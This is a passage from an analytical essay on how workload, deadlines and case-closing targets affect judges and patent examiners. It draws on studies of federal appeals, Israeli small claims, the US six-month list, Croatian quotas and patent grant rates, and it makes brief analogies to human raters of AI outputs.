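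Newman (2017), in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, rejected Lavie's charge. Jon Newman is a senior judge and former chief judge of the Second Circuit, so he was defending his own court, but he also counted the cases on its calendars by hand. Filings rose by 66 percent between 2001 and 2005, but the number of cases that panels considered rose by only 16 percent, from 1,325 in the term beginning in August 2000 to 1,531 in the term beginning in August 2004. Many of the immigration appeals were still waiting, and the court's pending appeals from government agencies grew from 312 at the start of 2002 to 4,924 at the end of 2004. The court began sending batches of asylum cases to panels without oral argument only on September 30, 2005, when Huang's data end.

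This corrects the estimated size of the shock. If the judges' own load rose by about a sixth, either a moderate increase had a large effect on civil appeals or the effect came partly through the staff who screen and prepare cases. The rise in early dismissals fits the second explanation.

Newman also disputes that judges save time by affirming. He says a reversal often has to deal with only one winning argument, while an affirmance has to answer all the loser's main arguments. He lists decisions against the trial court that took 3 to 7 pages and affirmances that took 20 to 35. He picked the examples himself, but the point is fair, and it weakens the theory that busy judges affirm because the opinion is quicker to write. It doesn't affect the simpler theory that hurried judges miss errors.

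His last objections are that the mix of cases probably changed a little and that Lavie doesn't identify any affirmance that should have been a reversal. Lavie concedes that he can't tell corner-cutting from a change in the docket. Huang partly answers the objection about the mix. Civil filings in the flooded circuits declined gently, as they did elsewhere, and reversals also fell within narrower groups of cases. Still, only two courts were flooded, and something else may have happened in both. The surge probably reduced reversals, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither side has shown whether the additional affirmances were mistakes.

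### Adding judges instead of cases

If heavier caseloads make judges reverse less often, adding judges should lead to more reversals. Howell (2026) tested this in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* by matching more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appellate courts between 1970 and 2024 to the laws that created new seats on those courts. Howell suspects that busy judges affirm without looking closely because most appeals fail, so affirming is usually right. More colleagues would give them time to review each case more carefully.

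Each added seat was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to +1.31. The paper's results table gives 0.3 points instead, so the estimate itself is a little uncertain. At 0.50 points per seat, a court that gained six judges would go from reversing 27 percent of cases to reversing 30 percent, which would matter to a lot of litigants. For the same six judges, the interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. The result is compatible with Huang's, but also with no effect.

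The estimate is imprecise partly because legislatures seldom add many judges at once. Only four of the courts had a usable expansion of four or more seats: Colorado and Michigan in 1974, Virginia in 2021, and Arizona in 2022. When Howell compared courts that had large expansions with the others, the result depended on how "large" was defined. Across the definitions based on authorized seats, it ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 0.6 points.

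The outcomes are also noisy, since the software sorted opinions into wins and losses differently from a human reader about 14 percent of the time. New judges may also reverse more or less often than the old ones for reasons unrelated to workload, and Howell did not separate the two groups.

To check whether the choice of data could explain the state study's result, Howell repeated part of Huang's study. In the federal courts' administrative records, which Huang had used, reversals in the Second Circuit fell during the vacancy crisis and again during the surge, as he had reported. In CourtListener, the free database of opinions used in the state study, they stayed flat throughout. CourtListener has nearly all published opinions but only some of the unpublished ones. Howell argues that a database that misses a large, well-documented change in the federal courts is unlikely to reveal a smaller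 one in the states.

That seems reasonable, but Huang's 2007 draft found that published reversals had declined too, and CourtListener should contain those. The difference may arise because the draft used percentages for both flooded circuits together, while Howell plotted raw counts for one. The successful half of the replication confirms that Huang described his records correctly, but it uses the same records, so it adds no independent evidence about why reversals fell.

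Howell did find one hint in the expected direction. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which relieved its regular judges of some work. The circuit's reversal rate in the remaining cases rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to other circuits when Howell analyzed individual opinions. When Howell used yearly averages instead, the rise was small and statistically insignificant.

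### What judges did with lighter and heavier loads

An Israeli experiment offers more direct evidence of how carefully judges work. In 2012 the Israeli courts appointed six senior registrars, officials with full judicial powers in small civil cases, to try out evening hearings. The courts placed them in two of the country's six districts because the courthouses there were in convenient city-center locations and already had guards nearby in the evening. The appointments cut each judge's civil caseload in those districts by about 14 percent. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) uses the appointments to study workload.

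They took a random sample of 2,085 small claims from all six districts, before and after the change, and left out claims that the new registrars had decided. The courts assigned small claims by rotation, so judges could not pick the interesting ones. The judges also had no reason to change their behavior to impress researchers, because the official purpose of the program was to test evening hours.

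With fewer cases, the judges were more likely to hear witnesses and to decide a claim on its merits, and they wrote more elaborate opinions. Plaintiffs were at least 18 percent more likely to win everything they asked for, and they recovered at least another 13 percent of the sum they claimed. *Judging Fast or Slow*, a follow-up on the same appointments, found that women and Arab plaintiffs benefited especially. One explanation it considers is that judges' implicit biases may matter more when they are short of time.

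Engel and Weinshall couldn't check whether the extra victories were deserved, because only two of the sampled cases went to appeal. But hearing witnesses is part of examining the substance of a case, and these judges did more of it when they had the time.

An older study, *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel* (Beenstock and Haitovsky, 2004), found that appointing more judges didn't increase the total number of completed cases, because the existing judges each completed fewer. The number of completed cases doesn't show whether those judges worked less or spent more time on each case, as the small-claims judges apparently did, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

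*Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions* (Shumway and Wilson, 2022) examines what happens when a judge who hears appeals over Social Security disability benefits retires and the remaining judges have to take on more cases. These judges are already expected to issue 500 to 700 dispositions a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. After a retirement, each remaining judge's dispositions rose by 5 percent for six months. The appeal process allowed Shumway and Wilson to hold the mix of cases fixed, and they found that the share of favorable decisions fell by 1 percent. They estimate that this small change left 16,600 people without an award they would otherwise have received.

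We can't assume that all 16,600 were entitled to benefits. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* reports that approval rates on appeal fell from over 70 percent to around 50 percent between 2008 and 2014, and that judge turnover and new training explain about a third of the decline. With standards changing that much, it is hard to say what the correct rate was. But the retirements do show that a claimant's chances depended slightly on whether a judge handling other people's cases had just left.

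Prosecutors also adjust when a court is short-staffed. Yang (2016), in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, studied vacancies among the federal trial judges who hear criminal cases. Places with more vacancies might differ in other ways, so she focused on vacancies that arose because a judge had died or become eligible for a pension, which have little to do with local crime. During vacancies, prosecutors dismissed more cases. The defendants they did prosecute were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison, although those already in jail awaiting trial were more likely to go to prison. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang estimated that the vacancies at the time reduced the number of prison inmates by 1,000 a year, or 1.6 percent.

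Most of this could happen even if judges read every file as carefully as before. A prosecutor who expects a long wait for trial has a reason to drop a weak case or offer a better deal. Something similar may have happened in the flooded circuits if more parties settled. Engel and Weinshall also mention a study of Pennsylvania courts that found no statistically significant relationship between caseload and sentencing.

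### The meal-break study

The most famous finding about tired judges is among the least secure. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics, including Weinshall, who also worked on the small-claims study, replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, and they generally fared worse. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Howell notes that the finding has not been replicated.

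The dispute is a warning about any study that uses a case's place in the queue to measure fatigue. If harder or weaker cases tend to come later, judges will seem to be getting tired when only the cases are changing. Studies of AI raters could presumably make the same mistake, for example if the software shows short comparisons first and leaves the long ones for the end of a shift.

### How far the caseload evidence goes

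These studies make it hard to believe that decisions depend only on the merits of each case. Increases in workload that had nothing to do with the disputes made people less likely to win a reversal in federal appeals, a payment in Israeli small claims or a benefit in American disability hearings. The size of the effect varies too much between courts to give a general rate, and the study of added judgeships is too imprecise to provide one.

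The evidence about accuracy is much thinner, because none of these researchers had an independent record of the right answers. The Israeli small-claims study comes closest to measuring accuracy, since it recorded what judges did as well as who won. It supports the idea that many judges use spare time to examine cases more closely, as the state supreme court judges did when they had less time pressure. If the same is true of people who judge AI outputs, a longer queue could change their verdicts even when the outputs are the same.

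## What happens when judges are measured on the cases they close?

A heavier caseload leaves judges less time for each case. A deadline can have a similar effect without adding cases, because it makes some of them urgent on a date unrelated to their difficulty. Many governments set judges a *closing target*, a number of cases they must finish in a set period. Croatian judges who keep missing their targets can lose their jobs. The United States puts much milder pressure on its federal trial judges, who have life tenure. Twice a year it publishes a list of the matters each judge is late in deciding.

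### The six-month list

In the late 1980s, many American lawyers and politicians thought civil lawsuits took too long and cost too much. Petkun tells the history in *Nudges for Judges*. A task force convened by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, recommended publishing each judge's undecided motions (requests for a particular ruling, such as summary judgment). The task force believed judges with large backlogs would speed up if the public could see those backlogs. Congress adopted a version of the idea in the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990.

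The list comes out every March 31 and September 30. It shows each judge's motions that have waited more than six months and civil cases more than three years old. The six months start after a 30-day grace period, so a judge has at least seven months to rule. A motion is listed only if it is still undecided on one of those two dates. Depending on the filing date, a judge can take almost thirteen months to decide a motion and never have it listed.

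Judges aren't fined or paid less for being on the list, but one told researchers that "no judge likes being on this 'report of shame.'" In 2018 a federal appeals court noted that a trial judge had issued a three-line order granting summary judgment just before the March deadline, and suggested that the judge had hurried to avoid the stigma. A large backlog can also have practical consequences. In 2017 the chief judge of a federal court in Mississippi temporarily stopped a colleague from taking new civil cases because more than fifty motions before that judge had been pending for six months or longer.

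Petkun counted summary judgment rulings by calendar day for 2005 to 2014 and found large spikes just before the two deadlines. Most people probably won't find this surprising. The more important question is whether the hurried rulings are any worse.

### Two days' difference in filing

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, studied this using an odd feature of the rules that gives motions filed days apart very different deadlines. If a lawyer filed a motion on August 29, 2011, the judge had 214 days, until March 31, 2012, to decide it and keep it off the list. A motion filed on August 31 missed the cutoff for the March list, so the judge had 397 days, until September 30. Whether a motion was filed two days earlier or later probably has little to do with how strong or complicated it is, so any large difference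 in what happened next is likely to come from the deadline.

They hand-coded 758 summary judgment motions filed in August and September 2011, and also used the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each list. On average, the list shortened the wait for a ruling on a motion by 10 to 30 days. A 2018 draft estimated 10 to 40 days, according to Suja Thomas's review of it on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship.

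Some motions took longer because of the list. In the published article, these were the motions with the least pressing deadlines, presumably because judges put them aside to work on the urgent ones. The draft also describes a delay for motions that had already missed a deadline. Once a motion has appeared on the March list, deciding it in April brings no more credit than deciding it in September. Judges left about 20 percent of the motions that missed the March deadline until the last three weeks before the September one.

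The draft also found that the three-year rule for whole cases didn't make cases close faster. Judges already finished most cases within three years, so the rule rarely affected them. A deadline changes behavior mainly when it is close to the time people would have taken anyway.

The draft reported that rulings close to a list date were 18 percent more likely to favor defendants, and that higher courts were 40 percent more likely to remand cases that judges had closed in list weeks. These are relative increases, so a 40 percent rise could mean going from 5 remands per hundred appeals to 7, or from 20 to 28. The published article is more cautious and describes its evidence of additional errors as only suggestive.

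The caution seems right. The comparison by filing date is fairly clean because judges don't choose when lawyers file. The remand figure is less so, because it compares cases by the week they closed, and judges choose when to rule. If they put off their hardest cases until just before a deadline, higher courts would send back more of the cases closed that week, even if the judges had worked on them as carefully as usual.

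### Half a million motions

Petkun used the filing-date comparison on a much larger scale. His 2021 draft covers nearly 500,000 summary judgment motions from 2005 to 2014, more than 250,000 of them with a recorded outcome. This allowed him to use a *regression discontinuity*, which looks for a sudden jump in results at a cutoff. His cutoffs are March 1 and August 30, the filing dates at which a judge's deadline becomes six months later. If motions filed on either side of a cutoff are otherwise alike, the jump measures the effect of the extra six months.

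*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) reports that judges decided motions with the shortest deadlines about 14 percent faster than those with the longest. The *Supplemental Appendix* (Petkun, 2025) gives the difference as about 0.76 months, or 23 days, when the average motion takes 5.4 months. Motions just before and just after the cutoffs were similar but not identical. For example, the share from prisoners' rights cases was about 2 percentage points lower just after a cutoff.

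The 23-day gap may overstate how much time the list saves per motion. If de Figueiredo and colleagues are right that judges postpone motions with distant deadlines, part of the gap comes from those motions slowing down. In an extreme case, the list could speed up urgent motions by 11 days and delay the others by 12. The gap would still be 23 days, but litigants as a group would have gained nothing.

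Petkun separately estimates the overall saving by calculating how long motions would have taken without the list. He estimates that the list reduces total waiting time by about 4 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval in his main estimate runs from a reduction of about 9 percent to an increase of about 1 percent, so he can't rule out that it saves no time. He also assumes that motions with the most distant deadlines take as long as they would without deadlines. If the list slows those motions down, 4 percent is too high.

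Some of the time saved on the motion is lost later in the lawsuit. The figures in the 2021 draft imply that having six months less to rule shortened the wait for a ruling by about 22 days but shortened the whole case by only about 13. Petkun suspects that judges cut corners and that somebody has to deal with the consequences later. That is plausible, since a hurried ruling could leave questions that the parties have to argue again. It's hard to be sure, because the calculation compares motions that took equally long to decide, and those with different deadlines may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

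The best evidence on accuracy comes from appeals. When judges had the extra six months, higher courts affirmed their judgments about 4 percentage points more often. Losing parties appealed about equally often on both sides of the cutoffs, so the difference probably isn't due to a change in who appealed. When Petkun moved the cutoffs to false dates one or two months away, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deadline caused it.

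Still, the 4-point estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8. When Petkun compared only motions filed within a week of a cutoff, the estimate was zero, although a sample that small could easily miss a difference of this size. In 2021 he called the evidence on quality mixed, while the 2026 article counts more reversals among the list's drawbacks. It's reasonable to believe that shorter deadlines make faulty rulings somewhat more common, but another test would be useful.

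The larger study gives little support to the idea that deadlines help defendants. Petkun could reproduce that result with a simple statistical model, but it disappeared when he used the discontinuity. He found no clear change in how often judges granted or denied motions. Hurried judges may still make more mistakes in both directions, which wouldn't show up in the totals. If ten plaintiffs wrongly lose and ten defendants wrongly lose, each side wins as often as before.

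In the 2021 draft, the list's effect on speed was about a quarter larger for judges under 60, about a third larger for non-white judges, and slightly larger for women. Petkun suggests that these judges may have better prospects of promotion and so more reason to protect their reputations. He also considers the possibility that they have to work harder than their colleagues for the same recognition. Magistrate judges responded less than life-tenured judges, which doesn't fit the promotion explanation very well, because magistrate judges serve fixed terms and may hope for a permanent judgeship.

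### Croatia's monthly rush

Croatian judges face a stronger version of the same pressure. *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* (Chen and Nagarathinam) describes a system in which the Ministry of Justice assigns points to each type of case and sets the number judges must earn each year. A routine enforcement action counts for only a fraction as many points as a contested trial. The annual target for a civil judge in a municipal court is equivalent to about 165 standard cases.

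The president of each court checks the judges' progress every month. A judge who falls behind gets a written warning, and the president must refer persistent shortfalls to a disciplinary body. Judges who repeatedly fail to reach 80 percent of the target can be removed, while exceeding the target improves a judge's chances of promotion. A single bad month rarely leads to a sanction, but judges still have a reason to look on schedule at the end of each month.

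Chen and Nagarathinam studied about 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. On the second-to-last working day of a typical month, courts closed about 60 percent more cases than on an average day, and on the last day they closed roughly twice as many. The pattern appeared in every year and at each level of court. The paper also cites studies that found similar behavior among other workers with targets. US Navy recruiters relaxed their standards at the end of a quarter, and federal officials signed lower-quality contracts in the last week of the financial year.

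Judges also decided cases sooner after the last hearing when they ruled late in the month. Losing parties were about 9 percent more likely to appeal decisions from the last ten days of a month. Since only about 4.3 percent of all cases led to an appeal, that is about 4 more appeals per thousand cases. The estimate hardly changed when Chen and Nagarathinam allowed for differences between months, weekdays and years.

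### Were the late decisions worse?

Croatian judges decide when to close a case, so this study has nothing like the arbitrary filing dates in the American ones. Chen and Nagarathinam acknowledge this problem but argue that it works against their finding. They say a judge who needs points quickly would pick easy cases, which people appeal less often. If judges were instead saving difficult cases for the end of the month, the cases closed then should take longer after the last hearing, but they take less time.

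This is a good argument, but there is another possible explanation. The paper says there is always a queue of cases that need only a final revision or a written opinion. Judges would naturally finish these cases on the 30th, and they end in a judgment, which the loser can appeal. Settlements close when the parties agree, and those parties have little reason to appeal. If the end of the month has more judgments and fewer settlements, the appeal rate will rise even if judges write every judgment with their usual care. The court records include the type of decision, but it isn't among the controls that Chen and Nagarathinam list. Comparing judgments only with other judgments would help settle the question.

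Appeals are also an imperfect measure of error, because they show only that the loser was unhappy and thought a higher court might help. A short, hastily written opinion could provoke an appeal by failing to explain a correct result. Chen and Nagarathinam report how many people appealed but not how many won. The American evidence is better in this respect, because Petkun could see what the higher courts did.

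In the Croatian paper, Chen and Nagarathinam matched cases to the accounts of the companies being sued. Their most dramatic result is that companies with a ruling in the last ten days of a month had profits about a third lower afterwards than companies with earlier rulings. They found no similar difference in the year before the ruling, which supports the result.

I would expect most readers to find a third too large, and there are good reasons for doubt.

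The date of a ruling would have to matter a great deal to produce such an effect. The estimated gap comes from companies with earlier rulings, whose profits rose by nearly half, while profits at companies with late rulings stayed about the same. It's hard to see why a ruling on the 10th of the month would help a company that is being sued so much.

The way the paper measures profit may be part of the explanation. Chen and Nagarathinam use the logarithm of profit plus one, which exaggerates changes close to zero. On this scale, a fall in profit from 10,000 to 9,000 counts as about 0.1, and a fall from 10,000 to zero counts as 9.2. If 4 companies in every 100 went from 10,000 to zero and the rest didn't change, the average would drop by 0.37. The paper's estimate is about 0.39, so a small number of companies could account for nearly all of it. The logarithm is also undefined for companies that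 made substantial losses, and the paper doesn't explain how it treated them.

The findings on appeals and profits are also hard to reconcile. Late rulings led to only about 4 more appeals per thousand, so nearly all of the supposed damage would have to come from rulings that nobody challenged. The end-of-month rush is well established and the rise in appeals is probably real, but the profit estimate needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

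### Why didn't scoring reversals prevent the rush?

Croatian judges rushed to close cases even though their evaluations also counted mistakes, an obvious safeguard against trading quality for speed. The evaluations included the share of a judge's decisions that higher courts upheld, measured over several years, and rewarded judges for having few reversals.

Some arithmetic suggests why. If late decisions lead to 4 more appeals per thousand, a judge who decides 165 cases a year, half of them in the last ten days of a month, will face about one additional appeal every three years, and the higher court may well uphold the decision. Such a change would barely affect a score that combines several years of decisions, while a shortfall in points shows up in the next monthly report. Under the earlier rule for when careful review is worthwhile, the chance that anyone discovers a particular mistake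 is too low to matter much.

A company that checks a few percent of its raters' judgments and reports the results months later could have the same problem. This is an inference from courts, but it assumes only that raters, like judges, pay more attention to a target they will miss this week than to an error someone may find next year.

The level of the target also matters. In 2020 the Croatian ministry raised targets in several divisions, in some by as much as half. One proposal would have raised the target for investigating judges from about 600 matters a year to 900, or from fewer than three a day to more than four, assuming about 220 working days a year. At the High Commercial Court, roughly half of the judges couldn't meet the 2020 target. The judges' association warned that such quotas would push its members toward rubber-stamping. The association had an interest in lower targets, but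 when half the judges on a well-regarded court can't meet a target, laziness is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Targets and pay in other courts

The US Department of Justice has set immigration judges a target of 700 completed cases a year, or slightly more than three a day over 220 working days. Judges in disability appeals are expected to make 500 to 700 decisions a year, or about 2.3 to 3.2 a day. Whether that is enough time depends on the files. A judge might decide an undisputed case properly in an hour, while a disputed one with years of medical records could take days. A simple count gives both the same credit, so it rewards judges for finishing easy cases and hurrying the rest. Croatia reduces this problem by giving judges more points for harder types of case, but cases of the same type can also differ a lot.

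Disability judges granted slightly fewer claims when a colleague's retirement left them with more cases, but that doesn't measure the effect of the target. Chen and Nagarathinam mention the immigration target but give no evidence of how it affects accuracy.

Spain went further and tied part of judges' pay to workload benchmarks known as *módulos*. Its Supreme Court struck the scheme down as a threat to judicial independence. A judge who earns more by closing more cases has a reason to hurry, and therefore a financial interest in how a case ends if one way of ending it is quicker than another. A defendant who can end a lawsuit with a single motion may then have an advantage unrelated to the law.

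China ties judges' bonuses, promotions and demotions to targets for closed cases and reversals. Brazil publishes each judge's productivity every year, and the Netherlands funds its courts according to their weighted caseload. These systems put very different amounts of pressure on individual judges, so the Croatian results may not apply to all of them.

### Delay also does harm

These targets were introduced to address a real problem, which was delay. While a motion is pending, both sides may keep paying lawyers to gather evidence about claims that the ruling could eliminate. People waiting to learn whether they will get a benefit or owe a large sum may have to postpone other decisions. Petkun also cites evidence that companies are willing to pay for faster court procedures.

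Delay can harm applicants long after the decision. *Nudges for Judges* cites a study of disability applicants by David Autor and three colleagues. When the initial decision took 2.1 months longer, applicants' long-run employment was 3.5 percent lower and their annual earnings 5.1 percent lower. People trying to show that they can't work have a strong reason to stay out of work while they wait, and they may find it harder to return afterwards. For these applicants, a slow, careful decision isn't necessarily better than a faster one with a slightly higher risk of error.

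Targets can also reduce delay by far more than the six-month list does. Malaysia cut its backlog by roughly half in two years after it set quotas for whole courts, according to Chen and Nagarathinam. They don't say what happened to the quality of the decisions. A large backlog can itself make judges hurry, so clearing it might eventually give them more time per case, if the quota doesn't rise as soon as they catch up.

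We can use Petkun's estimates to roughly compare the benefits and harms of a shorter deadline. Suppose 1,000 motions have a deadline of seven months instead of thirteen, and the losing party later appeals in 200 of the cases (the 200 is our assumption). Each lawsuit ends about 13 days sooner, and higher courts affirm about 8 fewer of the 200 appealed judgments. That is one fewer judgment affirmed for about every 125 lawsuits that end 13 days sooner.

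Many people would accept that exchange in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but fewer would in a case about someone's right to stay in the country. The calculation also makes the shorter deadline look better than it is, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody appealed. If the same share of the 800 rulings that nobody appealed became faulty, there would be 32 more mistakes, and no higher court would correct them.

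## When does pressure produce approvals, and when rejections on technicalities?

Deadlines made American trial judges faster without clearly changing how often they granted motions, while overloaded appeals courts seem to have let more rulings stand. Pressure evidently doesn't affect every reviewer the same way. A good first guess is that a hurried reviewer picks the outcome that is quickest to write up and least likely to be successfully challenged. That may be an approval or a *rejection on a technicality*, meaning one based on a formal or easily checked fault, such as a missed deadline, without judging the substance.

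Andrei Shleifer similarly wrote, in remarks to Epstein and colleagues, that judges with weak incentives "need to move cases through" and avoid being overturned too often, and that neither constraint is very strict.

### How paperwork can flip the choice

The earlier calculation compared approving an item unread with reviewing it carefully. Many reviewers can also reject on a formal ground, so they have two shortcuts to choose from. The expected costs to the reviewer are

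$$C_{\text{approve}} = k_A + d\,(q_A L + v), \qquad C_{\text{reject}} = k_R + (1-d)\,(q_R L + v)$$

Here $k_A$ and $k_R$ are the value of the time it takes to write up an approval and a rejection. As before, $d$ is the share of faulty items, $L$ is the penalty for a discovered mistake, and $v$ is how much the reviewer personally minds making a mistake. The chance of discovery is $q_A$ for a false approval and $q_R$ for a false rejection.

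We keep the assumptions from the earlier example: $20 an hour, ten minutes of reading for careful review, one faulty item in ten, a 5 percent chance that someone discovers a false approval, a $50 penalty, and a reviewer who doesn't mind being wrong. Suppose also that someone discovers 2 percent of false rejections, and that writing up a decision takes 15 minutes with reasons and one minute without.

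| Paperwork rule | Approve unread | Reject on a formal ground | Review carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rejections need reasons | $0.58 | $5.90 | $4.13 |
| Only approvals need reasons | $5.25 | $1.23 | $7.87 |

Under the first rule, the reviewer approves all the items, including the tenth that are faulty. Under the second, with the same items and penalties, the same reviewer rejects every item in which they can find a formal fault. If formal faults are unrelated to substance, nine in ten of those rejections are false. With these penalties, the reviewer switches from approving items with formal faults to rejecting them once an approval takes about two minutes longer to write up than a rejection.

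Most items are sound, so rejecting them unread is usually a mistake. A reviewer who cared enough about being right to pay more than about $5 to avoid each mistake would go back to approving items unread, even under the second rule.

Approvals and rejections also differ in how likely they are to be challenged. Approved applicants don't complain, and the victims of a false approval are often strangers who never hear of the decision. A rejected applicant has reason to complain, but may not have a lawyer and can do little to dispute a technical ground such as a date stamp.

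Trial judges' writing habits fit this pattern fairly well. *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* (Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker, 2007) recorded every judicial action in a thousand cases from four jurisdictions and found that judges fully explained only 3 percent of their orders. The judges wrote more in cases that were later appealed and less in prisoners' cases. Hoffman and his colleagues hypothesize that judges write because they fear reversal, and their data don't rule this out. Difficult cases may instead attract both long opinions and appeals.

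### Patent examiners, who must justify a rejection

American patent law resembles the first row of the table. The Patent Office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. A rejection also usually starts an argument, because the applicant can amend the claims, dispute the examiner's reasons or appeal.

Some rejections take much more work than others. A patent examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding a single earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover a part, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners have an average of 19 hours for the whole job, including reading the application, searching earlier inventions, and answering the applicant's lawyer.

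Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, made use of the fact that the patent office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade, presumably because it expects better examiners to be faster. Each promotion cuts the time by 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner at grade GS-14 has about half as much as one at GS-7.

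For the 2014 working paper behind the article, Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, along with the pay grades of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners who cover the same technology. Examiners who win promotion may have been more generous from the start, so the study compares each examiner's decisions at different pay grades.

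| Pay grade | Hours allowed for an application on artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, with separate controls for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

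Examiners granted 68 percent of applications overall, so a rise of 11 to 19 points is large. The study's estimates of the effect range from 9 to 19 points across its checks. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7.

Grant rates jumped at each promotion, and growing experience doesn't seem to explain why. Examiners gain experience as they move up, but they are promoted on different schedules and some stay at one grade for years, so the study could separate the effect of experience from that of promotion. Grant rates eventually drifted down again while examiners stayed at the new grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was about 7 percentage points lower than on arrival. If experience made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause,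 since examiners get raises without changing grade and grant rates don't rise with those.

Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign off on more of their own decisions, and supervisors may informally trust people more as they rise. Still, grants also went up at the earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same. Obviousness rejections, which take the most work, fell the most consistently, while rejections for ineligible subject matter or lack of utility, which need no search, didn't fall at all. Examiners who were slacking off might have cut back on every type of rejection.

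### Were the extra patents weaker?

Experienced examiners might grant more patents because they have learned to recognize good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether owners later renewed the patents. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, so a patent they let lapse probably wasn't worth much to them. Patents granted at GS-14 were 21 points less likely to be renewed after four years than those the same examiners granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

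The second figure, a 42-point fall in the renewal rate, seems too large. The study's estimates imply a grant rate of about 54 percent at GS-7 and 73 percent at GS-14, so roughly a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 would not have been granted at the GS-7 rate. If all of these extra patents lapsed and the others were renewed as often as before, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points. A 42-point fall means either that hurried examination also weakened patents that deserved to be granted, or that the comparison reflects something unrelated to time. A fall is still plausible, and even a smaller one would support the argument. Renewal also measures commercial value better than legal validity, since a valid patent can be worthless.

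A second study has a better measure of validity. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, looked at patents on approved drugs, most of which have an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The legal standards there are similar, but examiners have more time and work in teams, so their decision is something like a careful second opinion. The studies of overloaded courts didn't have this comparison.

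The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from *secondary* patents, which cover features such as a slow-release capsule. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but deciding whether a new capsule is obvious takes judgment and a wide search. If time is the problem, decisions on secondary patents should worsen more. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that Europe also approved fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of about 86 percent. The share for active-ingredient patents fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

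The drop in secondary patents lasted for several quarters and then faded. Examiners may have adjusted to the shorter allowance, or they may have relaxed for a while after getting promoted. In 2010, the office gave all examiners two more hours per application, whatever their grade. European agreement on secondary patents then rose, while agreement on active ingredients didn't. The extra time didn't come with a promotion, so this is good evidence that time itself matters.

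False approvals of this kind harm people who never deal with the examiner. A weak secondary patent can keep cheaper generic versions of a drug off the market. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary drug applications would bring generics to market earlier by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. They expect the savings on lawsuits alone to exceed the cost of the extra hours, although lower profits might discourage companies from developing some new drugs.

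### Rejecting without reaching the substance

Judges can end a case in many ways without deciding who is right. A prisoner who files a habeas petition, for example, is asking a court to decide whether the imprisonment is lawful. Federal law generally requires state prisoners to try the state courts first and to file within one year, so a judge can dismiss a late petition by comparing two dates, however strong the claim is.

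Congress wrote those limits, and judges must apply them even when they have time to spare, so such a dismissal isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid work. Measuring the effect of workload would require showing that the same court dismissed more petitions of the same kind on procedural grounds when it was busier.

Immigration appeals show more clearly how paperwork rules favor one outcome. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose surge of decisions flooded the federal courts after 2002, can dismiss an appeal on several formal grounds without considering its merits. A clerk could check most of these grounds in a few minutes. Those listed by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) include filing late, giving no reasons for the appeal, and promising a brief but not filing it.

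Even when a board member considers the merits, some outcomes require more writing than others. If the member thinks the immigration judge reached the right result and the case raises nothing substantial or new, the member affirms without an opinion. Sending the case back requires at least a brief order, and a case with a clear factual error may need a panel of three. Leaving the deportation order in place is the least work. Doing so approves the judge's decision and rejects the migrant's appeal, so whether the outcome is called an approval or a rejection matters less than how easy it is to reach.

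In February 2026 the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, tried to go much further. Its rule, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), would have made the board dismiss nearly all new appeals automatically unless a majority of its permanent members voted within ten days to hear them, before either side had filed a brief. With all 15 seats filled, hearing a case would have taken eight votes. The rule would also have cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10, making missed deadlines more common.

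### Was the motive backlog or policy?

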